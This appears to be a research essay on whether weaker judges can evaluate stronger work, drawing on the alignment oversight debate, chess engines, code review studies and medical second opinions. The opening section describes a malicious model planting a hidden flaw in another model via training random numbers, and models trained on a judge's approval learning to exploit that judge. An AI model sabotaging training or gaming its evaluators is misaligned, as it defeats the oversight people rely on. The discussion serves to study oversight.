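In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues that such examples mislead. He guesses that most of the things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, have flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects the same when people delegate research they don't understand well.

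Portable air conditioners were one of Wentworth's examples, and he and Christiano disagreed about how much better they work with two hoses than with one. Wentworth announced his measure in advance and ran a test. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), he reports that the second hose helped much less than either of them had predicted, but also that the measure mostly failed to capture what he wanted to know. This gives some support to his general point, since he had thought hard about what to check and still chose badly.

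Leike and Christiano reply that judges can have help. A helper can do the searching, so that the judge has only a single claim to check. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but confirming a bug is much easier once a language model has pointed to it. Christiano looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that a layperson could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them.

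Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. He considers juries very unreliable even though each lawyer in a trial can point out the flaws in the other's argument.

A judge can also reject whatever is too obscure to check, as Christiano suggests. This raises the catch rate but also the false alarm rate, because good work can be obscure. Leike accepts the extra false alarms. If a model's code relied on a hunch that some number was prime and the model could give no evidence for it, he would reject the code even though the hunch might be right. A judge who follows this rule can still accept work that seems clear but is wrong.

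Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that from AI much more capable than people. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines showing people in the thirteenth century a correct drawing of an air conditioner. They could not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know. He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

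In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that people don't have to check such plans and need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Since alignment research is their own speciality, they will be able to read and understand the model's work. The model could then work out how to align more capable systems. Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute this, but it means that people must be able to trust the model before its work goes beyond what they can follow.

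Both sides agree that checking gets harder when the performer is trying to deceive the judge. Leike gives the example of a malicious model that plants a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would find nothing wrong with the code. He concedes that if reviewers also cannot run the code safely, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

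Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can cause similar trouble without intent to deceive. If developers reward a model for work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Motwani and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model to write stories for a judge with a fixed list of criteria. The judge's scores rose steadily, but the new stories were not consistently better than the original model's in separate comparisons.

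How much this matters for alignment depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks that much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record, but that some is closer to philosophy and harder to judge. By January 2026, Leike too was reporting little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear standards of success. He proposed automating the areas where researchers can measure progress. Elsewhere, he proposed working around the models' poor judgment, for example by having them try many ideas and then repeat the most interesting experiments.

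Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this avoids the problem. Researchers cannot safely observe how a very capable model would behave when it could do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the result. They also have to combine many results, and they can do this wrongly even when every result is correct. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but they may all miss it one time in 10 if they depend on the same mistaken assumption.

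## Chess moves judged by weaker players and weaker programs

Weak chess players often criticise the moves of strong ones, and chess is one of the few fields where researchers can check whether the critics are right. Today's best programs play far better than any human, so their scores for moves are close to correct. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, uses chess as a model for studying human error because an algorithm can assess each decision.

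Skill at whole games has its own measure, the Elo rating, which depends only on results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who compete with one another, so comparisons between a program's rating and a human's are rough.

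### A weaker program judges the world champions

Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, describe how they used the chess program Crafty in 2006 to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. They took the champions' moves from title matches between 1886 and 2006. In each position Crafty gave a value, in pawns, to the move it preferred and to the move the champion had played. A champion's score was the average gap between the two:

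score = average of (value of Crafty's choice − value of the champion's move)

This is the loss V\* − Q\* from the performance difference lemma, with Crafty's estimates in place of the true values. Lower is better, and José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first.

Crafty looked 12 plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. Its rating was about 2620, lower than many of the champions' ratings, and readers objected that it was too weak to judge them. Some suspected that it would favour players of about its own strength.

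Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested the objection by making the judge even weaker. They had Crafty rescore the moves at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca stayed first at every depth, and Max Euwe and Steinitz, who had done badly at 12 plies, kept their places. They also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions each, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

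Guid and Bratko later tried three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. At every search depth, all three ranked Capablanca first, a control group of the other champions second, Euwe third and Steinitz last. A full rerun with Rybka 3 gave much the same order for all fourteen champions, but players with similar scores could change places. Crafty had rated Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 reversed their order. Bobby Fischer also did much better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

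The scores varied a good deal from program to program. Guid and Bratko warn against reading them as real losses, as some readers did in concluding that Crafty would gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves on average. When a program wrongly rates a good move as inferior, the player's score rises, which makes the player look worse. If this happens about equally often to every champion, all the scores rise but their order stays the same.

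But a stable ranking may still be wrong, since programs built in similar ways can share a bias. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, accept that the champions at the extremes of the ranking seemed well established, but other places changed with the depth of search, so they saw no reason to treat the 12-ply ranking as final. They add that a player who avoids complications will tend to score better than one who seeks difficult positions in order to win. Guid and Bratko agree that Capablanca's score partly reflects his liking for simple positions. They devised a measure of difficulty in 2006 to allow for this, but consider the problem unsolved.

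Karpov's play at the 1979 Montreal tournament shows how large the effect can be. He shared first place with Mikhail Tal, yet he chose Rybka 3's preferred move only 49.9% of the time, the lowest share among the ten players. In recent world championship games the usual share was 57.5%. Karpov's opponents chose the program's move even less often in their games against him, 47.2% of the time, which suggests the positions were hard.

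Regan's way of allowing for this is to predict how often a player of a given skill would find the best move in each position. The model gives the chance of choosing the program's i-th best move as

pᵢ = p₁^exp((dᵢ/σ)^c)

Here p₁ is the chance of choosing the best move and dᵢ is how much worse the i-th move is. A skilled player has a small σ and can tell apart moves of nearly equal value, and a larger c makes serious blunders rarer. When there are only two moves and they are equally good, the player picks each half the time. If the second is worse by σ, he finds the better one about 67% of the time. Regan fitted the model to world championship games and applied it to the positions Karpov had faced in Montreal. It predicted that Karpov would match Rybka 3 on 51.1% of his moves, very close to his actual rate.

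Regan and colleagues also report a test against ratings, which is stronger evidence than any ranking of champions because ratings come from results. They took seven groups of players, rated close to 2100, 2200 and so on up to 2700, and estimated each group's skill from its moves alone. The estimates put all seven groups in the right order, rising from 1.07 for the lowest to 1.32 for the highest. But even with nearly 44,000 positions, the gap between the 2600 and 2700 groups was only about twice its uncertainty (one standard deviation).

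### Thousands of moves or one

Guid and Bratko illustrate how unreliable such programs could be on a single position with one from Emanuel Lasker's game against Capablanca in St Petersburg in 1914, after White's 12th move. Ten programs, some of them versions of the same one, each searched the position to 12 plies. Five rated White slightly better, four rated Black better and one rated the position equal. The values ranged from +0.20 pawns, given by one version of Crafty, to −0.35, given by Deep Shredder 10. The next version of Deep Shredder gave 0.00.

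Judges this unreliable can still rank players because random errors average out over many moves. Suppose a program's value for each move is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 pawns, about the spread among those ten programs, and one champion really loses 0.05 pawns more per move than another. A program that compares one move by each of them will rank them correctly only 57% of the time. With 1,000 moves by each, the error in each average is about 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,000), and the program will almost always rank them correctly. Real comparisons need more moves than this because the quality of each player's moves also varies.

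Averaging removes only errors that are equally likely to go either way. If a program undervalues a certain style by 0.05 pawns per move, a player with that style will look 0.05 pawns per move worse, however many moves the program scores. Fischer's improvement under Rybka 3 may have come from such a bias. Guid and Bratko say that a program's own style may affect the rankings, though only to a limited extent.

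One game usually has too few moves for averaging to help much. Regan and colleagues estimate that a 40-move game leaves about 25 moves to analyse, after excluding the memorised opening and any moves played once the game is decided. They cite a game that the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov lost quickly. He accused his opponent of getting help from the chess program Rybka, because most of the opponent's moves matched the program's. Closer analysis showed that the moves were fairly obvious, so a strong player would probably have found them unaided.

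The grandmaster and researcher David Smerdon asked more than 4,000 people to look at seven games and say whether one of the players had cheated. They could see a chess program's evaluation after every move and use other programs as well. According to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Smerdon notes that the task was especially hard because nobody could follow one player through several games.

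### How players judge positions

Human judgment depends more closely on playing strength than these programs' judgment seems to. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each. The players had ratings from about 2000 to over 2800, so even the weakest were far stronger than an ordinary club player. They judged each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured how many steps each answer was from that of a strong program, Fritz 12.

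| Group | Rating | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 1.17 |

Ratings explained 44% of the variance in the players' errors, and an extra 100 rating points was associated with an error about 0.07 steps smaller. The positions were divided equally among the seven steps, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have had an average error of 12/7, or 1.71. The candidate masters, who had five seconds to look, did only slightly better. Taken together, the groups did worse on crowded positions, with about 25 pieces, than on those with about 16.

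Players would judge positions better with more time, so the result applies mainly to quick judgments. A spectator who glances at a master's game and says White is winning may be doing little better than guessing. Judging a position is also not quite the same as judging a move, but the two are closely related, since a bad move is one that leads to a worse position than another move would have.

Players' comments on their games also reveal something about how well they play. Scheible and Schütze (2014), in *Picking the Amateur's Mind*, collected 182 games that 130 players had annotated and posted on Chess.com. The players' average rating was 1462. They trained a program to predict from the comments whether a player belonged to the stronger or the weaker half. It scored 75.3% on F1, a measure that combines how many members of a group the program finds with how often it is right when it assigns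 someone to that group. Putting everyone in the same half would have scored 33.6%. Ranking all the players was harder, and the best versions picked the stronger of two players about 64% of the time.

Weaker players wrote more about single pieces and about captures, pins and forks, and used words such as "hoping" and "thinking". Stronger players wrote more about threats and weaknesses, and tended to call their opponent "white" or "black" where weaker players wrote "he". Some chess jargon, such as "blunder" and "tempo", was a sign of a weaker player. Scheible and Schütze did not test whether the comments were correct. The players also already knew how their games had ended, so outcome bias may have shaped what they wrote.

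Land (2023), a FIDE Master, gives an example of how a weak player's comment can be true and still miss the point. White starts by advancing the king's pawn two squares, Black brings out a knight, and White advances the pawn again to attack it. A weak player might say that Black can now bring out the other knight, which develops a piece and attacks White's pawn. Both statements are true, but White's pawn will take the first knight. Land thinks the same thing happens at higher levels, where a good player's comments may miss what matters most to a better one.

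### Learning to play from annotations

If good judgments of single moves and positions contain enough information to play well, a program should be able to learn chess from them. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) tried to teach a program this way, using annotations written mostly by grandmasters. Because these judges were strong players, their lack of skill could not explain any failure.

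Wirth and Fürnkranz began with a commercial database of more than five million games and found 86,767 with annotations. Annotators use six symbols for moves, from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good), and seven for positions, depending on who is better and by how much. These symbols have no exact numerical value, so the researchers turned them into comparisons. If an annotator had marked one position in a game as clearly better for White and another as equal, the program should score the first higher. They compared positions only within the same game, because annotators might use the symbols differently, and compared moves only when both were possible in the same position. This produced 5.05 million preferences between positions and 190,000 between moves.

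The next step was to turn the preferences into a way of scoring positions. The chess program Cuckoo describes a position p by 16 numbers, φ₁(p) to φ₁₆(p), such as the difference in material and the safety of the kings. It multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

f(p) = w₁φ₁(p) + w₂φ₂(p) + … + w₁₆φ₁₆(p)

A preference for position p over position q then means that f(p) should be greater than f(q). A learning algorithm looked for the weights that best fitted the preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz put these weights into Cuckoo and had different versions play one another at two seconds per move. Annotators often add a line of moves that should follow. The program learned best when it applied the annotator's verdict to the position at the end of that line, since a move's value depends on the moves that come after it.

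Preferences between positions produced much better play than preferences between moves, and using both was no better than using positions alone. Adding more games hardly helped. The learned versions all remained weaker than the original Cuckoo, whose programmer had set the weights by hand. The original used the same 16 numbers and the same kind of formula, so the formula does not explain why the learned versions were weaker.

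Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the learned weights undervalued the pieces. They attribute this to annotators commenting only on "interesting" positions, where it is not obvious who is better. Annotators don't point out that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is in trouble, so the program had little chance to learn it. To test this, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions that annotators had marked as decisive and removed another randomly chosen piece from the losing side. Training on these hopeless positions as well made the program stronger, which supports their explanation. But it still did not catch up with the original, so the lack of such positions was not the only problem.

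In an earlier study, which used only preferences between moves, Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, also measured how often different programs agreed with the annotators. The learned weights agreed on 65.1% of the pairs and the original Cuckoo on 66.2%. In games, however, the original had a rating of 2966, more than 300 points above the learned versions. A test on the annotated moves would have made the two look almost equally good, because it left out most of the easy decisions that a player must also get right. (A version with random weights had a rating of 2332, so the annotations had taught the program something.)

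Weaker annotators can be useful too. Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (*SentiMATE*, 2019) started with about 300,000 moves that players of widely varying strength had commented on in an online forum, and later added comments from other websites. One program picked out the comments about how good a move was, and another classified each as positive or negative. That left about 15,000 moves. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this classification from the board before and after the move, and used it to choose moves.

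The network had learned something about good moves from amateurs' comments. The resulting player won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, but it struggled to deliver checkmate, so the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish rated as ahead. It also won both its games against a version of DeepChess, another neural network, that looked only one move ahead. The programs played only two games because neither had any randomness, so a third would have repeated one of the first two.

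Ruoss and colleagues trained their grandmaster-level network on billions of moves. Stockfish had scored every legal move in each position, including terrible ones that no annotator would mention. Stockfish was also a stronger judge than those used in the other two projects, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the wider coverage mattered.

### Taking advice from stronger players

A weak player can also judge moves that stronger players suggest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed experiments in which a player gets advice from a program that may be friendly or hostile. The player picks a move before hearing the advice and again afterwards, to show whether the advice has any effect.

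A group of volunteers tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes their first game, in which Alex played against a chess program with help from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly tried to make him lose. Alex was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the American scale, and the advisers were rated up to about 1600. All four discussed the moves online for two and a half hours.

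Alex won. He said the advisers suggested many moves he would not have thought of but could recognise as good, and that he found evaluating moves much easier than coming up with them. Yet at the end he assigned a 70% probability to the wrong person being the honest adviser.

On move 21, Alex benefited from trusting a dishonest adviser. The honest adviser wanted to send the queen to an advanced square. The dishonest adviser also thought this was the best move, so he steered Alex away from it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played more cautiously. Analysis with a chess program later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from what might have been a losing mistake. Alex later turned down a good suggestion from the honest adviser because it gave up a pawn and looked suspicious.

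The win is weak evidence that Alex could recognise bad advice. The dishonest advisers gave mostly good advice early on to gain his trust, and one of them ran out of time to exploit that trust because the opposing program played so badly. The organiser also could not find an opponent that would reliably beat Alex when he played alone but lose to the advisers. Alex and the advisers were too close in strength, so nobody knows whether he would have won without help.

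In the second game the gap was wider. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He lost by checkmate on move 34. He made the decisive mistake on move 22, when a dishonest adviser told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time and captured the rook anyway. After the game he said he was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once the organiser told him, he correctly guessed the other. Max was better than Alex at telling who had lied, even though Alex won his game and Max lost. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, and he sometimes misunderstood the notation. The organiser never arranged a third game.

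A larger experiment gives a better idea of how well players can tell good advice from bad. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, tested 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon. The players judged 20 positions by choosing one of four values, two in White's favour and two in Black's. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser had a rating of 2335 and was right 75% of the time. The other played only for fun and was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each player had a chance to win $10 for a correct answer, which gave them a reason to take good advice.

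Before advice, the stronger half of the players were right 41.8% of the time and the weaker half 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. After they saw the strong adviser's answers, their accuracy rose to 50.8% and 42.5%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied his answers.

Some players knew which adviser they were hearing from, and others knew only that it was equally likely to be either. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players who didn't know the source could tell good advice from bad. Players who knew the source took it into account. When those in the weaker half disagreed with an adviser, they switched to his answer 39% of the time if they knew he was the strong one and 14% if they knew he was the weak one. The advice was a number with no explanation, and players had four minutes to reconsider ten positions. They might have done better if the advisers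 had explained their answers, though in the Deception Chess games the liars could offer explanations too.

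## Code review tested with planted bugs and project records

Researchers often plant bugs to measure reviewers' catch rates, because no program can list every bug in a piece of software the way a chess program can score every move. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, since a comment that matches no planted bug may still point to a bug that was already in the code.

### Large changes and scattered clues

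In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli describe an experiment with 50 people, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed three changes to a text editor. The first was small, with 31 lines of code and three bugs. The other two were large. One showed 233 lines and had ten bugs, and the other showed 490 lines and had nine. Most of the bugs in the large changes were planted. On average the reviewers caught 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Real changes rarely have so many bugs, and one participant remarked on how bad the code was.

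The large changes may have had harder bugs, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of bug that appeared in both small and large changes. The small change let users rearrange the columns in a list of files. The code that moved a column took its old position first and its new position second, but another piece of code supplied them in the opposite order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) caught this. The 490-line change had similar swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed it before any other large change, only 9 (36%) caught the first swap.

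Some bugs are visible only when a reviewer compares two pieces of code that each look fine alone. Baum and colleagues call these bugs *delocalised*. They expected people with better working memory to find more of them, so they tested 45 of the reviewers by having them memorise letters while doing arithmetic. The scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalised bugs found and practically zero with the number of other bugs found. The time people spent on the reviews correlated more strongly with the number of delocalised bugs they found, at 0.44.

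Baum and colleagues could not tell whether people did worse on large changes because they had too much to keep in mind or because they tried less hard. There are some signs that effort declined. Reviewers spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three.

If size is the problem, splitting a change into parts might help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2018) tested this with 28 developers and students. The researchers planted three bugs in about 100 lines of changes to a small computer game. Half the participants received these lines as one change, and the other half received them as two, one giving an enemy a new way of moving and the other reorganising existing code.

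The first group caught 20 of a possible 42 bugs (48%) and the second caught 17 (40%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting may have had no effect because both groups still had to read the same 100 lines. But the first group raised six false alarms and the second only one. That result is tentative because the numbers are small and the researchers compared several outcomes without correcting for the greater chance of a fluke.

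One of the false alarms came from a reviewer who objected that only one part of the program used a certain function, when several other parts used it too. Not knowing the rest of a program can therefore lead a reviewer to flag good code as well as miss bugs.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

How many bugs people catch also depends on what they are told to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change that let users register with a web service and contained two planted security flaws. The code protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly. It could also write users' private data to a log file when the database reported an error. Some participants received no special instructions, and the researchers told the rest to look for security problems, with or without a checklist.

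| Instructions | Reviewers | Caught the data leak | Caught the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers who got security instructions had eight times the odds of finding a flaw, where odds are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. Braz and colleagues describe these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but the share who found it rose about threefold for MD5 and fifteenfold for the leak. The checklists had no clear further effect, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws.

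Only one person without security instructions noticed the leak, and that person worked at a bank that had warned its staff about private data in log files. Many of the others said they had been thinking about something else, such as whether the code was easy to read. A low catch rate can therefore reflect what reviewers were paying attention to, and a single sentence of instruction may raise it. But more than half of those who were looking for security problems still missed the leak. Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing MD5, and telling people to look harder doesn't give them that knowledge. Telling them to look harder may also lead them to flag more good code.

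Using several reviewers is another way to catch more flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find security flaws planted in Anchor CMS, a program for running websites. According to Braz and colleagues, Edmundson's team warned that finding a flaw may take several reviewers, which could make manual review too expensive. If each reviewer had an independent 46% chance of noticing the leak, at least one of three would notice it 84% of the time. The real figure would be lower if finding some flaws takes knowledge that most reviewers lack.

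### Does skill at programming carry over?

Baum and colleagues and Braz and colleagues asked participants about their experience but did not test how well they could write software. Experience was a weak predictor of how well people caught bugs. In the text editor experiment, years of professional programming had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of bugs caught. How often people reviewed code had a correlation of 0.20 for all bugs and 0.31 for delocalised ones. In the security experiment, years of experience had no clear effect after the researchers allowed for other differences. However, people who said they thought about security when writing their own code were more likely to catch the data leak, which suggests that some habits carry over from writing code to reviewing it.

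Something other than experience must explain most of the differences between reviewers. Carver (2003) notes in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* that people's results vary widely even when they all use the same inspection method.

These results don't show that people who can't program could review code. Of the 50 people who reviewed the text editor, 49 had worked as professional developers for at least a year. Among people who can all do the work, the remaining differences in experience may matter little. An experiment that included people unable to write the program might find a much stronger link.

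### What project records show

The records of large software projects bear more directly on this question, because many people review parts of a program that they have never worked on. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied six releases of two such projects, Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (software for running cloud computing services). They treated each folder of code as a module. In a typical module, between 67% and 86% of the people involved had reviewed changes but written none.

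Thongtanunam and colleagues counted someone as a minor author if they had written no more than 5% of a module's changes in the six months before a release. They set a similar limit for minor reviewers, dividing the credit for each review among everyone who took part. They checked whether developers fixed any bugs in the module in the two months after the release.

Modules with a larger share of people who were both minor authors and minor reviewers were more likely to need such fixes. This held in five of the six releases after the researchers allowed for the module's size and how much it had recently changed. But in four releases, modules with a larger share of minor authors who did a lot of reviewing were less likely to have bugs.

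So people who write little of a module can still be useful judges of it, perhaps because reviewing teaches them how it works. But these reviewers were programmers themselves, and many were core developers of the project who may have written a lot of code in other modules.

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, studied 28,127 individual reviews of changes to the software of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and concluded that 54% had approved a change that introduced a bug. For each later bug fix, they found the lines it removed or altered and looked up which change had last touched those lines. If that change was older than the bug report, they counted it as the source of the bug.

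This method can wrongly count a change as having introduced a bug. Mozilla kept requests for new features in the same database as bug reports, and Kononenko and colleagues treated them all as bugs. If a developer altered some lines to add a feature, the method could count the earlier change that wrote those lines as buggy, even if they worked perfectly. It also missed any bug that nobody had reported and fixed by mid-2014. The paper cites earlier studies of Mozilla that put the share of changes that introduced bugs at 30% and 42%.

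We could not calculate the catch rate even from an exact figure, because the figure leaves out the bugs that reviewers stopped. Suppose reviewers approve 100 changes and 54 of them contain one bug each. Their catch rate would be 90% if they had already found 486 other bugs and had them fixed, but only 10% if they had found six.

The Mozilla records are more useful for comparing reviews. Reviewers let through fewer bugs if they had completed more reviews, and more bugs if they had more reviews waiting or were reviewing larger changes. The experience of the change's author made little difference in most comparisons. Together, the factors that Kononenko and colleagues examined explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in whether a review missed a bug.

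### Cause and selection in the records

Records like these can't show whether good reviewing caused the good results, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. A project may give its hardest changes to its best people. Suppose an expert misses a bug in 40% of hard changes and 10% of easy ones, while a novice misses a bug in 60% of hard changes and 20% of easy ones. The expert is better at both kinds, but if 80% of the expert's changes are hard, compared with 20% of the novice's, the expert misses a bug in 34% of all reviews and the novice in only 28%.

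Something similar probably happened at Mozilla. In two of the four sets of records, reviewers who commented more let through more bugs. They probably commented more on changes that already had problems.

The link that Thongtanunam and colleagues found could have another explanation. A module that many other parts of a program depend on may draw occasional contributors from across the project, and it may also have more bugs because it is complicated. In that case, keeping occasional contributors away would not make it more reliable. Researchers can adjust for size and recent activity, but these measure difficulty only roughly. Experiments with planted bugs avoid this problem when researchers randomly assign what each reviewer sees, but they use unfamiliar code and artificial mistakes.

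### AI reviewers

Language models can now do much of this work. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs, using code in which people had deliberately planted some. The company reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that such models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but the models also described problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

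Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models with 1,000 tests built from real bugs in the histories of 98 public software projects. Half the tests used bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out before the project *merged* the change (added it to the main program). The other half used bugs that reviewers had missed and someone later reported and fixed. In each test, an AI agent received the change and a copy of the whole program as it was at the time. The agent could search and run the program, and it then listed the problems it found in order of importance. Three language models decided whether any item on the list described the known bug.

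The best of the ten models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 79.6% of the cases that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later. The two rates average 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, a version from about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%.

Human reviewers had missed the bugs found later, so the figure of 64.2% means that people and models often miss different things. Together, they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in the test. People alone score 50%, but only because Yang and colleagues took half the bugs from each group. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed, so the true catch rates of people and models may be lower.

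The test also doesn't give a false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, but each test had only one known bug, so some of the other comments may have been right and others wrong. If the model had been limited to one comment per review, its catch rate would have been 48.3% for the first group and 36.2% for the second.

Yang and colleagues also found that people were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and models at noticing severe bugs. How they collected the bugs could explain part of this difference. When a reviewer misses a severe bug, users are likely to find and report it, so it enters the test as a human failure. Users would rarely notice hard-to-maintain code, so few misses of that kind would enter the test.

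### Judging from nearby code

Like the human reviewers in the text editor experiment, the models did worse on larger changes. Their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two large private programs belonging to one company, the models' results fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop.

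Such bugs are hard to judge because whether a step is locally correct depends on everything that came before it. In a school algebra problem, everything before the step fits on half a page, where the reader can see it. In a program, it includes all the existing code, and whether a change is correct may depend on one line in a file that the change never touches. A reviewer who reads only the new lines has to guess what that line does, and a wrong guess can make a bad change look good or a good one look bad.

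Giving the judge access to everything doesn't solve the problem. In the tests on public projects, the agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of their attempts. They commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%. In most of the failures, then, the agent had already opened the faulty file. To recognise a bug that depends on distant code, a judge has to search through many other facts about the program to find the ones that matter.

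An author's description of a change and comments in the code can also mislead a judge who doesn't look further. In one test, both said what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else, and every model approved it. In another test, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the same file against it.

An agent can avoid relying on such claims by running the program, but only about 8% of the agents' actions did this. Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, which sometimes exposed bugs the other models missed. When reviewing a change to a program that downloads videos, it retrieved about 25 old web pages from an internet archive, ran the new code and reported that, for one type of page, the code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine pages tested.

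## Second opinions in medicine

Doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, whereas in software, later bug reports show what reviewers missed. Medical researchers therefore frequently compare two doctors' opinions on the same case. The second doctor usually has the same training as the first, so these studies measure how much qualified judges vary. They don't test people who could not treat the patient themselves, although such people seem unlikely to be more consistent.

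### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who approve almost everything will almost always agree, even if neither reads carefully. Researchers allow for this with a measure called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 patient records and each flag 20 for poor care. They both flag 8 and both approve 68, so they agree on 76. If each had picked 20 records at random, they would on average both flag 4 and both approve 64, agreeing on 68. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Kappa is about 0.39 for the two NeurIPS committees, which agreed on 77% of papers when chance alone would have given 62.5%.

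Kappa doesn't show which doctor was right. The two doctors differed on 24 records, so if each record has one correct verdict, they made at least 24 errors between them. Finding out who made each error requires a reference diagnosis or later information about the patient.

### Diagnoses that changed

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) covers 286 patients whose primary care practices had referred them to the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 36 cases, was a more precise version of it in 188, and was distinctly different in 62, or about a fifth.

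The Mayo Clinic describes this as a study of diagnostic error. But practices tend to refer patients whose problems they can't work out, so its figures would not apply to ordinary diagnoses. The specialists could also order further tests, and a diagnosis that was reasonable at the first visit may change when the results arrive.

In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a rehabilitation specialist and an orthopaedic surgeon agreed on a new diagnosis for each of 485 patients. Their diagnosis matched the original surgeon's in 53% of cases, and 18% of the patients were told that their problem was not in the spine. Two doctors' joint view may be more reliable than one surgeon's, but it could also be wrong.

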